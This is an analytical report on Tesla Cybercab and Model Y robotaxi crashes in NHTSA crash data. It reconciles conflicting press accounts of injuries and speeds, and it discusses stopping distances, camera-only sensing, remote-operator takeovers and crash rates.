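The press accounts disagree about the injuries. Webtekno reported that two of the eight crashes involved injuries, both in high-speed trials with a test driver. Loynds instead describes a minor injury and a hospital visit after a 5 mph crash in Austin, no hospitalization after the 11 mph crash in Lehi, and an "unknown" entry for the 53 mph crash.

The two accounts can be reconciled on the number of injuries. "Minor W/O Hospitalization" is a standard entry in the injury field, and Waymo used it for its Philadelphia crash. Loynds's remark that nobody was hospitalized in Lehi seems to paraphrase that entry. If so, there was a minor injury in Lehi as well as in Austin, which matches Webtekno's total of two.

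Loynds and Webtekno give conflicting accounts of the speeds. If the injuries were in Austin and Lehi, both Cybercabs were moving slowly. Webtekno may instead have counted the "unknown" entry in Philadelphia as an injury, but the other injury would still be from the 5 mph crash in Austin. Webtekno's claim that both injuries came from high-speed crashes is therefore wrong unless Loynds misreported the Austin speed. Loynds is more likely to be right, having given a speed and an outcome for the Austin crash, while Webtekno's summary describes the two crashes together. It is just possible that "high-speed" described the tests and that the cars had slowed down in traffic before they crashed, but nothing in Loynds's account suggests this.

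The eight Cybercab crashes appear to have led to one minor injury that involved a hospital visit and probably one that did not. Nobody has publicly settled whether anyone was hurt in Philadelphia. The Tampa crash and the four driverless crashes had no reported injuries.

More people could have been hurt than there were injury crashes. The injury field records only the highest severity alleged in each crash, so one entry can cover several people. It also doesn't identify who was hurt, so the person who went to the hospital in Austin may have been the test driver, a colleague in the other seat or someone outside the car.

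The Cybercab was going 5 mph in the crash that led to a hospital visit, but another vehicle may have been going much faster. In a similar crash in July 2025, an SUV hit a Model Y in Tesla's Robotaxi service from behind. According to the narrative Electrek reproduced, the Model Y was in a right-turn lane, yielding to cross traffic and creeping forward at up to 2 mph. The safety monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation.

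Tesla's entry for that crash lists a minor injury "with hospitalization". Here the word covered a checkup for someone who felt sore, rather than the hospital admission it usually suggests. The Dallas pothole crash in The Machine Record has the same label, based on a rider's allegation. The Austin test-car injury may have been just as slight, or it may have been more painful than "minor" suggests, and the entry alone isn't enough to tell which.

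The injury field for the Philadelphia crash may always say "unknown", since Tesla has no duty to find out whether anyone was hurt. The field for the April 2025 Las Vegas crash still said "unknown" more than a year later. A collision at 53 mph could easily have hurt someone, particularly if the other car was stopped or crossing the highway, but everyone may have been unhurt if both cars were traveling in the same direction and only scraped each other.

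### How one fast crash became four

Electrek's report of 16 November opened by saying that none of the four driverless Cybercabs had been going faster than 5 mph, while the crashes with a test driver included one at 53 mph on a highway. It then argued that speed was the biggest limitation of Tesla's self-driving program. The opening mentioned only that one fast crash and didn't mention injuries.

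AutoSpies repeated this opening with few changes the next day. On 19 November, Loynds gave details of the individual crashes, including the low speeds in two of the test-driver crashes. By 20 November, AutoPro was calling all four test-driver crashes high-speed, though it gave a speed for only one of them, the 53 mph crash in Philadelphia. Webtekno also linked the injuries to high-speed testing.

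Two of the four cars with test drivers were going 5 and 11 mph, and the accounts give no speed for the Tampa crash. People most likely think of this group as the fast one because it includes the 53 mph crash and the other group was slow. That contrast is easier to remember than the individual speeds, and it makes it natural to assume that speed caused the injuries.

AutoPro also wrote that the test-driver crashes happened in states that had not yet licensed robotaxis. That can't be right for Austin, because Tesla was already carrying passengers there in driverless Cybercabs.

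AutoPro dates all four crashes to September, which helps to distinguish them from a Cybercab crash that became better known after someone took photographs.

### The Cybercab without its door panel

In the first full week of October 2026, a Reddit user posted pictures of a gold Cybercab on South Broad Street in Philadelphia, a little over a mile south of City Hall. The whole outer panel of the driver-side door was missing, exposing the inner frame and wiring. The user hadn't seen the crash but thought it looked low-speed.

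Lambert (2026) says in *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* that the damage supports that guess. The window glass was intact, and the structure under the panel didn't look bent. The only other damage was some crumpled trim below the door and scuffing toward the rear. A dark sedan had stopped right behind the Cybercab, but Lambert couldn't tell whether it was involved. There was no information about injuries or who was at fault.

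The damage was probably less serious than the missing panel makes it look. The Cybercab's body panels are molded plastic with the color mixed into the material. Tesla joins each colored skin to a plastic backing piece and attaches the panel with fasteners that a mechanic can reach from the inside. A glancing blow could plausibly pull off such a panel without damaging the door behind it much.

This crash almost certainly isn't the Philadelphia crash in the federal data, which happened on a highway at 53 mph, in September if AutoPro is right. The photographed car was on a city street in October, and its damage suggests a much lower speed. Loynds mentions two incidents in the Philadelphia area but lists a different city for each of the four test-driver crashes, so only one of those crashes was in Philadelphia and the second incident is probably the one in the photographs.

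It doesn't seem to match any of the other seven reports either, because the driverless crashes were all in Austin and the remaining test-driver crashes were in other cities. At least nine Cybercab crashes were therefore publicly known by mid-November, eight of them in the federal data.

Tesla may have had no duty to report the ninth. It had no Pennsylvania permit for automated vehicles, so a human was probably at the wheel, either driving or supervising. The order doesn't apply to a human driving without assistance, and if driver assistance was engaged, the lost panel alone wouldn't have required a report.

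If the crash had put someone in a hospital or set off an airbag, Tesla's report would probably have reached NHTSA in time for the November release. That release has no matching report, which suggests that the crash did neither, or that driver assistance was off. This assumes that NHTSA followed its usual publication schedule and that Tesla reported on time.

### What a supervised crash can reveal about the software

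In each of the four test-driver crashes, either the human driver or the software may have made the Cybercab's last decision before the impact, and even a perfect account of who hit whom would not show which one did.

"Engaged" means only that driver assistance was in use at some point within NHTSA's 30-second window. A car traveling at 53 mph covers more than 2,300 feet in that time. The test driver in Philadelphia could have taken over almost half a mile before the collision, or the software could have been steering right up to the impact.

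The Cybercab in the Austin crash was moving at 5 mph. If another car hit it from behind, the software may have braked for a shadow and surprised the driver following it, which would be a serious software error if it happened often. Or the software may have been handling the traffic well, and the test driver lost confidence and braked unnecessarily. The Cybercab may also have been slowing for a red light while the driver behind looked at a phone. All three sequences could produce the same speed and injury entries, with driver assistance engaged.

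A crash is easier to interpret when the car hits something that was standing still in front of it, because neither the system nor the human avoided the collision in time. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transportation accidents, examined two such crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into the back of stationary vehicles at highway speed while Ford's BlueCruise system was steering and controlling the speed.

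If the Philadelphia Cybercab ran into a stopped car in this way, the crash would be evidence of a software failure. The test driver would also have failed to prevent it, but that is a weaker criticism than it first appears, because a supervisor who intervened at every hazard would defeat the purpose of the test. By the time it is clear that the car isn't going to brake, the supervisor has less room to stop than an ordinary driver would have had. At 53 mph, the car travels another 117 feet if the supervisor takes a further 1.5 seconds to react. A human driving alone might have avoided the same crash by braking earlier.

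Supervision also keeps some software errors out of the crash reports, because the order doesn't require a report when a test driver catches a mistake before the car hits anything. Four serious crashes could have come from software that rarely needed help, or from software that needed it every few miles and had very attentive drivers. The count measures how the drivers and the software performed together, so it can't be used to predict how often the same cars would have crashed with nobody at the wheel.

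The test cars may also have been running different software from the Cybercabs carrying passengers in Austin, because engineers use test cars to try out changes. A fault in the test software matters more to those passengers if their version shared it than if Tesla fixed it before release.

Tesla could answer most of these questions from the cars' data. A record of the steering, braking and acceleration, and of when the driver took over, would show whether the driver or the car acted last. Video would usually show whether the action made sense. Electrek has called on Tesla to release the narrative, software version and video for another crash, in which a Tesla using driver assistance was involved and a motorcyclist died. The same material would be enough to show whether the Philadelphia crash was a failure to brake at 53 mph or another driver's mistake.

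## Do the crashes point to a weakness in the technology?

Electrek thought the crashes did point to a weakness, and called speed the "biggest limitation" of Tesla's self-driving program in the opening that AutoSpies reproduced. Its argument is that Tesla keeps its driverless cars off fast roads, so they crash only at low speed, while the fastest crash happened in a car with a human supervisor. AutoPro similarly called high-speed driving the program's largest technical barrier.

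Tesla has not shown that a Cybercab can drive itself unsupervised on a highway, because it kept its driverless cars off highways in September. The eight crashes are poor evidence on the separate question of whether the software drives worse at high speed.

### What changes between 5 and 53 mph

After a car's driving system recognizes an obstacle, the car continues at the same speed until the brakes act, then travels farther as it slows down. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the rate of braking, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

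The table assumes a 0.5-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The middle row uses the speed at which a Model Y robotaxi hit a pothole in Dallas, according to The Machine Record.

| Speed | Distance before the brakes act | Distance while braking | Total | Kinetic energy relative to 5 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 1.1 m | 0.4 m | 1.5 m | 1 |
| 29 mph | 6.5 m | 12.0 m | 18.5 m | 34 |
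| 53 mph | 11.8 m | 40.1 m | 52 m | 112 |

At 5 mph, the system can avoid a stopped car that it first recognizes from 1.5 m away. At 53 mph, it has to recognize the same car from 52 m away, where the car looks about 35 times smaller. If it doesn't recognize the car until it is 40 m away, it will still be going about 29 mph when it hits the car.

The system could avoid late braking by reacting to weaker evidence, but then it would brake more often for things that aren't there. Such unnecessary braking is a nuisance in a parking lot, but it is dangerous on a highway because the driver behind needs a long distance to stop.

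Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a Cybercab at 53 mph has about 112 times as much as one at 5 mph. A crash releases nearly all of that energy if the car hits something solid and stops, but only a small part if it scrapes another car going the same way. An error that bends a bumper at 5 mph can kill someone at 53 mph, so speed matters even if the software makes no more mistakes on a highway than in town.

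### Do the crash speeds support the argument?

The speed in a crash report doesn't show how fast the car had been traveling earlier. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15400* (2026), a Model Y robotaxi was following a construction truck down a residential street in Austin when the truck stopped abruptly and reversed into it. The robotaxi's recorded speed is 0 mph, although it had been driving moments earlier.

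The driverless Cybercabs in Austin probably spent much of their time at 30 mph or more, because traffic on the city's larger surface streets moves that fast. They had no reported crashes at those speeds in the November data. If anything, this counts slightly in the software's favor.

For a few weeks the Cybercab crashed only at walking pace, but Tesla's automated driving system has crashed at higher speeds in the company's other robotaxis. Besides the Dallas pothole incident, TechSpot, a technology news site, describes a collision with an animal at 27 mph in September 2025, and Fortune describes a robotaxi that hit a fixed object at 17 mph while driving straight.

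The highway limit and the narrower reporting rules for test cars would probably have produced the contrast between the two groups even if the software were equally good on every road. The contrast also depends heavily on the Philadelphia crash, without which the highest known speed in either group would be 11 mph.

A single fast crash is also too little data to estimate a rate. The average number of such crashes over the same driving could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 (a 95% confidence interval).

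Crashes in customers' Teslas provide a much larger sample. Motorhead counts 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which an airbag deployed and a Tesla was using driver assistance, 536 on highways and 414 on other roads. In Tesla's October safety report, 42% of the miles driven with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) were off highways. Dividing each count by its share of the miles gives a crash rate about 7% higher off highways. With the 36% share from Tesla's November 2025 report, the off-highway rate would be 37% higher.

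These numbers don't show that Tesla's driver assistance crashes most on highways, but they don't rule out a problem with speed. Human drivers usually have far fewer crashes per mile on highways, which have no intersections, driveways or oncoming traffic. A system that crashes at about the same rate on highways as in cities may therefore be doing relatively badly on highways. But the crash count appears to include Autopilot, Tesla's older and more highway-oriented system, while the mileage covers only Full Self-Driving. That would make the highway rate look too high.

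Motorhead uses the same figures to argue that city driving is the harder problem, which is nearly the opposite of Electrek's case. Airbag crashes off highways rose 186% in a year, compared with 160% on highways. But Tesla's customers also shifted their driving toward city streets. Between the two safety reports, miles off highways grew about 29% relative to highway miles, while crashes off highways grew only about 10% relative to highway crashes. The periods don't match exactly, but the extra city driving seems more than enough to explain the larger rise in crashes off highways.

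The best evidence for Electrek's view is Tesla's decision to keep driverless cars off highways, which added an hour to one Cybercab rider's trip, as Lambert reported. If Tesla trusted its software at 65 mph, it would have a strong commercial reason to use it on highways. But Tesla may be less worried about driving fast than about stopping. A driverless car in trouble can often safely pull over or wait on a city street, but if it stops in a highway lane, the traffic behind may hit it.

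Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two US crashes in which people died when Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. Most of the Cybercabs in the eight reports were moving faster than these Teslas, but the danger came from the speed of the surrounding traffic.

### Driving by cameras alone

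The Cybercab has no lidar, and critics often treat this as the underlying weakness in Tesla's system. A camera records the color and brightness of a scene but doesn't measure distance, so Tesla's software has to estimate it from how large objects look, how they move between frames and how they appear from different cameras. The software can do this well for familiar objects in good light, but the images give it less information in the dark or when the sun shines straight into the lens.

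Lidar measures distance directly, by timing pulses of laser light. A pulse takes about 350 billionths of a second to reach an object 52 m away and return, and lidar sends out many thousands of pulses a second to build a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. It supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. But heavy rain, fog and spray can scatter the pulses, and lidar can't distinguish a red traffic light from a green one.

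Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better. It also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in frequency of the returning wave. But its picture is coarser, and a stopped car can be hard to distinguish from a bridge or a roadside sign.

Tesla does without them partly because each one adds to the cost of a car it wants to build in very large numbers. Musk also argues that people drive with their eyes and a brain, so cameras and good enough software should suffice. And he has argued that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which to rely on when their readings conflict.

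The last point has some merit. Suppose that cameras and lidar each miss one obstacle in 10,000, and that their misses are unrelated. A car that brakes whenever either sensor detects something will miss only one obstacle in 100 million, but it will also brake for the false alarms of both. In practice the benefit is smaller, because the misses are partly related. Fog, for example, can cause both sensors to miss the same obstacle. Tesla avoids disagreement between sensors by relying on cameras alone, but this also makes the car less likely to detect camera errors.

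It's hard to settle the dispute with crash data because companies that choose different sensors also differ in many other ways. Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar, and claims 16 times fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You* (2026). But Waymo also has detailed maps and many more years of driverless service. Its record shows that a car with all three kinds of sensor can do very well, but not how much of that is due to lidar.

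NHTSA provides more direct evidence against relying on cameras. In October 2024 it began investigating Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Radar in particular would have had an advantage in these conditions. Tesla's early limits on night service and Musk's remark about gray kittens also suggest that the company saw low contrast as a problem.

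But Tesla has since relaxed those limits. Loynds reported that by 19 November Tesla was offering robotaxi rides around the clock in every city it served. Either better software had made up for some of the cameras' weakness in the dark, or Tesla had decided to accept more risk. Crash reports from November and December should help show which explanation is right, since the earlier Cybercab reports cover few night miles.

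Tesla can also cite the crash narratives it has released. *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, from Electrek, which often criticizes the company, mostly cleared the automated system but found some of the crashes concerning. Still, a crash in which someone else hit the car is little evidence of how well the car can see.

The figures from Europe can't be used to compare safety because they don't include mileage. In *150 vs. 1*, Matta cites official Belgian data showing one collision under Full Self-Driving away from motorways, compared with 150 for Teslas that people were driving themselves. The two rates would be equal if people drove 150 times as far by hand as with the software, which is quite possible for a feature new to the country.

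Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence on its supervised system, acknowledges a related difficulty. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and that choice may depend on the time of day or the difficulty of the road. Tesla partly addresses this by testing on fixed routes in six European cities and separating the results by weather and time of day. But a human driver is also watching the road in these tests, so even a perfect result wouldn't prove that cameras are enough for a car with no driver.

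Adding radar doesn't guarantee safety either. The two Ford Mustang Mach-Es that ran into stationary vehicles had both radar and cameras.

### Would lidar have prevented any of the eight crashes?

No published account of the eight filings links a crash to a sensor or to something the cameras failed to detect. For the four test-driver crashes, the redactions make it impossible to establish such a link from the filings for now. The reporting form has no field for why a driving system made a mistake, so Tesla could have explained one only in the narrative.

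Among the driverless crashes, the pothole and the drop off the curb are the most likely to involve sensing. Both are changes in ground height, which lidar can measure but a camera has to infer from shading and edges. Lidar might have picked out the curb more reliably, but it would have helped less with a pothole full of water, because the surface of a puddle reflects a weak signal and hides the depth.

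Even so, lidar wouldn't have helped if the Cybercab had detected the curb but wrongly classified it as drivable. The filings record the time of day and the weather, which would at least show whether it was dark or wet, but the press accounts leave them out.

Lidar would probably have made little difference in the two collisions in which another vehicle hit the Cybercab. Even if a car stopped at a red light detects a vehicle coming up behind it, it often has no room to get out of the way.

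### Mistakes that never become crashes

A car can run a red light and hit nothing because the cross street is empty. NHTSA's reporting order doesn't cover such mistakes, although they can be far worse than clipping a curb at 3 mph. Evidence of them comes mainly from passengers and bystanders.

The best-known account of a bad Cybercab ride is by Jeremy Clarkson, the British motoring broadcaster, who booked two rides in Texas for his *Sunday Times* column. According to Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, the first Cybercab stopped around the corner from the pickup point and stayed there while its onboard assistant said it was moving. A Tesla representative told Clarkson to cancel and order another.

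The second car drove normally at first, but Clarkson reported that it then ran red lights and braked hard for obstacles that weren't there. It also struggled to respond to a self-driving shopping cart crossing its path. At the destination it kept going, gave a message that it was looking for a safe place to pull over, and passed several spots he thought were fine. He was worried for about ten minutes.

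If the car did run red lights, that failure is more serious than anything known about the four driverless crashes. But this is one passenger's account, and Potter mentions no video or data from the car to support it. A passenger can't always see what made a car brake. Texas also lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, which British law does not allow, so a visitor could mistake a legal turn for a violation. Nothing in the summary indicates whether the car was turning.

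Clarkson is also an entertainer, and Tesla sued the BBC over his 2008 *Top Gear* review of its first car and lost. This doesn't mean he made the story up, but his column is a reason to look for better evidence, and it can't show how often such errors happen.

Some of what he describes has appeared on video elsewhere. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that NHTSA contacted Tesla within weeks of the service's 2025 launch, after people filmed robotaxis braking erratically and driving on the wrong side of the road. Those were Model Ys with older software and an employee on board. More recently, TechRadar reported that a passenger filmed the robotaxi that drove into plastic posts, and a petition recorded in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) links to three videos as evidence of speeding in school zones. People rarely post footage of uneventful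 trips, so videos can show that an error happened but not that it is common.

These errors also don't all point to the missing lidar. Braking for an obstacle that isn't there could be a camera problem, and lidar might have prevented it by measuring distance directly. But lidar can't detect the color of a traffic light or read a school-zone sign, and a car that passes several good places to stop has probably made a poor decision about what it saw. If Clarkson's account is accurate, Tesla would have to fix the most dangerous mistake on his ride with its cameras and software, even if it added every sensor that Waymo uses.

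## How do the crashes fit Tesla's wider robotaxi record?

By November 2026 Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, including the four driverless Cybercab crashes, according to Brad Munchen, a critic of the company who writes as Motorhead. The others involved Model Ys, and those with public narratives were much like the Cybercab crashes. Most happened at very low speed, and in about half another road user ran into the robotaxi.

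### From 14 crashes to 43

Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) put the total at 14 in mid-February. By May, when Tesla released its crash narratives, the total was 17. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) summarizes each crash. Judging by the report numbers, the three added since February were one crash from January and two from March.

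The total reached 22 in July, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In August, Sawyer Merritt listed two more crashes, which Alvarez describes in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026). Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi NHTSA Data* identifies Merritt as a Tesla investor and analyst.

| Data published in 2026 | Robotaxi crashes since July 2025 | Source of the total |
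|---|---|---|
| February | 14 | Bloomberg Government |
| May | 17 | Alvarez |
| July | 22 | Electrek |
| August | 24 | July total plus Merritt's two |
| November | 43 | Motorhead |

Munchen divides the 43 crashes into 19 with a safety monitor on board and 24 without. The driverless crashes began in May 2026, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

These figures fit the earlier totals, since the 18 driverless crashes from July to September and one more with a monitor account for the whole increase from 24 to 43. Munchen and Merritt draw very different conclusions about Tesla, but they don't disagree about the number of crashes.

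### Which Cybercab crashes the 43 includes

The total almost certainly includes the four driverless Cybercab crashes and excludes the four test-car crashes. NHTSA lists the driverless Cybercabs in one file with the Model Y robotaxis, and the test cars in another with other driver-assistance crashes. All versions of a report go into a single file, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), so an update shouldn't cause a crash to appear in both.

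The monthly numbers are further evidence that Munchen's total leaves out the four test Cybercab crashes. All eight Cybercab crashes appear to date from September, but Munchen lists only six driverless crashes for that month. The test cars' crashes don't fit among the 19 crashes with monitors either, because 17 of those had happened by March. Adding the four gives a total of 47 for Tesla's robotaxis and test Cybercabs together.

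### A quiet June and a busy August

Merritt's two crashes both happened in June while Tesla's cars were stationary. In Austin, an SUV changing lanes hit another car and then the side of a robotaxi waiting at a red light. In Dallas, a parked vehicle reversed into a robotaxi in an alley. Neither robotaxi had a rider, and nobody was hurt.

Munchen counts three crashes in June. The third is probably a crash Electrek described a month earlier, in which an SUV reversed into the front of a Model Y robotaxi in an Austin parking lot. A tow truck removed the robotaxi, so Tesla had to report the crash within five days, and it appeared in the July data. Merritt's list covered only the August release.

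By Tesla's account, other drivers caused all three June crashes. Only the parking-lot report complicates this, because its narrative describes the Model Y coming to a stop while its coded field lists the movement as "Backing". The car may have been trying to get out of the SUV's way.

The May crashes look worse for Tesla. A construction truck reversed into one robotaxi, but another drove itself into a chain, and a remote operator drove a third into a tree stump.

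Crashes rose to nine in August while Tesla was adding cars quickly. Electrek's June figures were about 16 active robotaxis in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. By mid-August, volunteers had logged 143 in Austin, 22 in Dallas and 25 in Houston. The later figures include every car that someone had spotted, so they exaggerate the growth, but the fleet was clearly much larger. The monthly crash counts therefore can't show whether the crash rate per mile rose.

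If four of September's six crashes involved Cybercabs, driverless Model Y crashes fell from nine in August to two in September. That drop could be chance. If the expected number of Model Y crashes was the same in both months, 11 crashes would split at least that unevenly about one time in 15.

### Slow collisions and things that don't move

Alvarez attributes eight of the first 17 crashes to other road users, seven to contact by Tesla's automated system and two to remote operators. These numbers support Electrek's view that most of the crashes weren't the system's fault, but only because the two remote-operator crashes aren't counted against it.

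One of the seven is also hard to blame on it. A dog ran into an intersection in front of a robotaxi going 27 mph, and the car braked and steered away before they touched. The other six all involved something stationary:

- a curb behind a parking space
- a wooden electrical pole in an alley
- the bed of a parked tow truck
- a trailer hitch sticking out into a street
- a metal chain across the entrance to a parking lot
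- uneven pavement that punctured a tire, after which the car hit a curb while pulling over

The Cybercabs that hit a pothole and dropped off a curb fit this list well.

The speeds are similar too. The median for the 17 crashes was 2 mph, and ten happened at 5 mph or less. Four crashes drawn at random from the 17 would all be that slow about one time in 11, so the Cybercab's crashes were on the slow side but not remarkably so.

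Tesla's robotaxis have repeated at least one mistake, hitting a chain across a parking-lot entrance. In the crash listed above, a Model Y hit one in Austin at 6 mph in September 2025. In the May 2026 crash, the robotaxi hit one in Dallas at 5 mph. Tesla evidently hadn't fixed the problem completely in eight months. Its reliance on cameras may be part of the reason, but Waymo's cars hit chains too, despite having lidar. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars over software that made them hit chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News.

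The reports can also be wrong at first. Tesla corrected two of the 17 to remove airbag deployments and tows that hadn't happened. The Cybercab entries could change in the same way.

### How a remote operator takes over

In five of the 43 crashes, a remote operator was driving. Companies differ on whether they allow remote driving. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven of them in February 2026, and Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote staff can only give information or advice, which the truck acts on only if it can do so safely (Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, Nuro and Waymo also told Markey that their remote staff don't drive the cars.

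In its reply of 26 March, Tesla described a different arrangement, in which its internal software assigns a robotaxi's request for help to an operator in Austin or Palo Alto. The operator can give the car advice, change its route, reboot its systems or move it a short way forward or back. If none of that works, the operator may take direct control.

The operator can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in the letter Tesla says it must be stationary. The software checks the connection and the car's condition, and the automated driving system has to grant access. The operator can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla says the purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for emergency workers or its own field staff.

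Markey had also asked for details of any crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla didn't answer that question, although by then its operators had driven two robotaxis into objects. It also didn't say how often operators step in or how long signals take to reach the car, and it cited trade secrets for information it withheld.

The delay matters even at these speeds. Nuro told Markey that its total delay was a few hundred milliseconds. At 9 mph, a car travels about four feet in 0.3 seconds, before the operator has begun to react to the screen.

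### What happened in the remote-operator crashes

In July 2025, a robotaxi stopped on the right side of a street in Austin and didn't move forward. The safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator accelerated the car, turned it left across the street, and drove it up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.

*Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the monitor had minor injuries. This crash is probably one of the two injury crashes that Munchen counts among cars with monitors. CBS News dated the second of those injuries to October, but the only October crash in Alvarez's list is the one with the trailer hitch, which touched only a side mirror.

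In the January 2026 crash, also in Austin, the operator drove straight ahead into a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph, scraping a fender and a tire. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* puts the monitors behind the wheel in both cases. They were more likely in the passenger seat, where Tesla normally put them in Austin and where they couldn't easily have steered.

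The Houston crash in May was the mildest of the three. A Model Y was stuck on a dead-end residential road, and while getting it out, the operator drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

All three speeds were within the 10 mph limit. The limit probably kept the damage small, but the operators still hit large stationary objects that a driver in the car would usually have seen, except perhaps the stump.

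The other two crashes came later, and less is public about them. They may be among the minor collisions that Loynds mentions, including one with an SUV at 0.4 mph.

Electrek and Loynds both point out that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. But crash reports leave out takeovers that ended safely, however many there were. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be a much worse record than five in 50,000, and Tesla hasn't published the total.

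### Why Tesla reported its system as engaged

Munchen objects that Tesla reported its automated driving system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, although a human was driving. NHTSA's 30-second window could explain this. "Engaged" is the correct entry if the system was on while the car waited for help and the operator hit something within 30 seconds of taking over.

Tesla may also regard the system as still running during a takeover. In its Houston narrative, Tesla describes the system as "being supported remotely" out of the dead end, although the operator was steering. Either way, the entry helped the public, because the order covers only crashes in which a system was engaged. If Tesla had answered no, it might not have had to report these five.

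The code for a remote operator is also easy to misread as meaning that someone was driving the car remotely. NHTSA defines a remote operator as someone outside the car who is capable of remote driving, fallback or assistance, so readers need the narrative to tell whether the operator was driving.

### Is remote driving compatible with Level 4?

Munchen uses the five takeovers to question Tesla's claim that its robotaxis are Level 4, but rightly concedes that the takeovers don't disqualify them. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself but doesn't have to finish every trip, and in at least four of the five cases the robotaxi was already stopped or stuck.

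It is harder to judge whether the cars had stopped somewhere safe. A car can reasonably wait on a dead-end road, but if it needs a human to move it off a railroad crossing or out of the middle of an intersection, the system hasn't completed its own fallback. There is some reason for concern, because Tesla justifies remote driving in its letter by the need to move cars that may be in "a compromising position". However, none of the three crashes with detailed narratives clearly began with a car in such a position.

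There is also evidence that the system can handle a failure. When the Model Y in Austin punctured its tire, it slowed and began pulling over by itself, which is the kind of response Level 4 requires. It clipped a curb on the way.

But the car isn't driving itself at any level while a remote operator is steering and braking. Tesla's service is best described as Level 4 driving with occasional remote human driving, at least if the cars reliably stop somewhere safe before an operator takes over.

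Waymo sets different limits on its remote staff, who answer questions or suggest a path that the car can reject. Specially trained staff also have a tool that can prompt a stuck car to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but Waymo told Markey that it had used this tool only in training.

Munchen found no crashes that happened while a car was being driven remotely in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. For Waymo, this is mostly because it doesn't drive its cars remotely. Advice from remote staff could still have contributed to a crash, and without remote driving, a stuck car may have to block the road until someone arrives.

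Remote driving is a bigger issue for the Cybercab than for the Model Y. Nobody can get into a stranded Cybercab and drive it away, so Tesla has a stronger reason to move it remotely. The Cybercab also has no monitor to intervene if the remote operator makes a mistake. In a report on the companies' replies, Senator Markey's office argued that fully driverless cars need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a human backup.

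### A pothole at 29 mph and a row of plastic posts

Two Model Y crashes from the same summer and early fall help put the Cybercab's in proportion.

In the September crash in Dallas, a Model Y hit a pothole at about 29 mph, and a rider later reported seeking medical care. The crash narrative reproduced in The Machine Record doesn't mention any braking or steering to avoid the hole.

The Cybercab that hit a pothole at 5 mph may have slowed down for it, but the Model Y in Dallas was still going at an ordinary city speed. The Dallas crash is therefore better evidence that the software missed a pothole, although human drivers can easily miss one too, especially near roadworks. If the rider's account is correct, the crash also shows that hitting a pothole isn't always trivial.

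The other is the collision with plastic posts in Austin, which a passenger filmed and TechRadar reported on 20 August. In the video, the robotaxi crept forward, backed up and crept forward again before it drove through the posts with a thud.

The hesitation suggests that the software detected an obstacle and then responded incorrectly. But Tesla's remote staff can also nudge a car forward or back, and the video alone doesn't rule out that they did so here. A record of the commands sent to the car would show whether they did.

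Tesla had to report the crash if it damaged the car or the posts. It may be one of the nine driverless crashes in August, but no published account matches it to a federal report. If the posts only bent and sprang back, the crash may not be in the data.

The error resembles the Cybercab's drive across the sidewalk. In both cases the car was moving slowly enough to have plenty of time to stop, but it crossed an edge that most drivers would recognize as the limit of the road.

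## Does the Cybercab crash more often than human drivers or other robotaxis?

There isn't enough public data to answer this for the Cybercab alone. Tesla's whole driverless fleet, mostly Model Ys, had about one reported crash per 83,000 miles through September 2026. Press comparisons put human drivers at one crash per 200,000 to 500,000 miles, but those figures leave out many of the small incidents that robotaxi companies must report.

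### Why a crash count needs a distance

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. Four crashes would be a terrible record for a taxi fleet over 40,000 miles but a very good one over 4 million. The number of registered cars is a poor substitute for distance.

Only four of the eight crashes count toward a driverless crash rate. The other four happened in cars with test drivers, which drove a separate distance under narrower reporting rules and would need their own rate.

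Tesla's mileage totals don't separate the Cybercab from the Model Y. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) has one chart of paid robotaxi miles, from before the Cybercab entered public service, when the car was doing only road tests and employee rides on the factory campus. For the third quarter, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's results, gives a total of nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometers, or about 2 million miles, for the whole service. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles for the two models together. Kothari couldn't tell whether that total included supervised driving.

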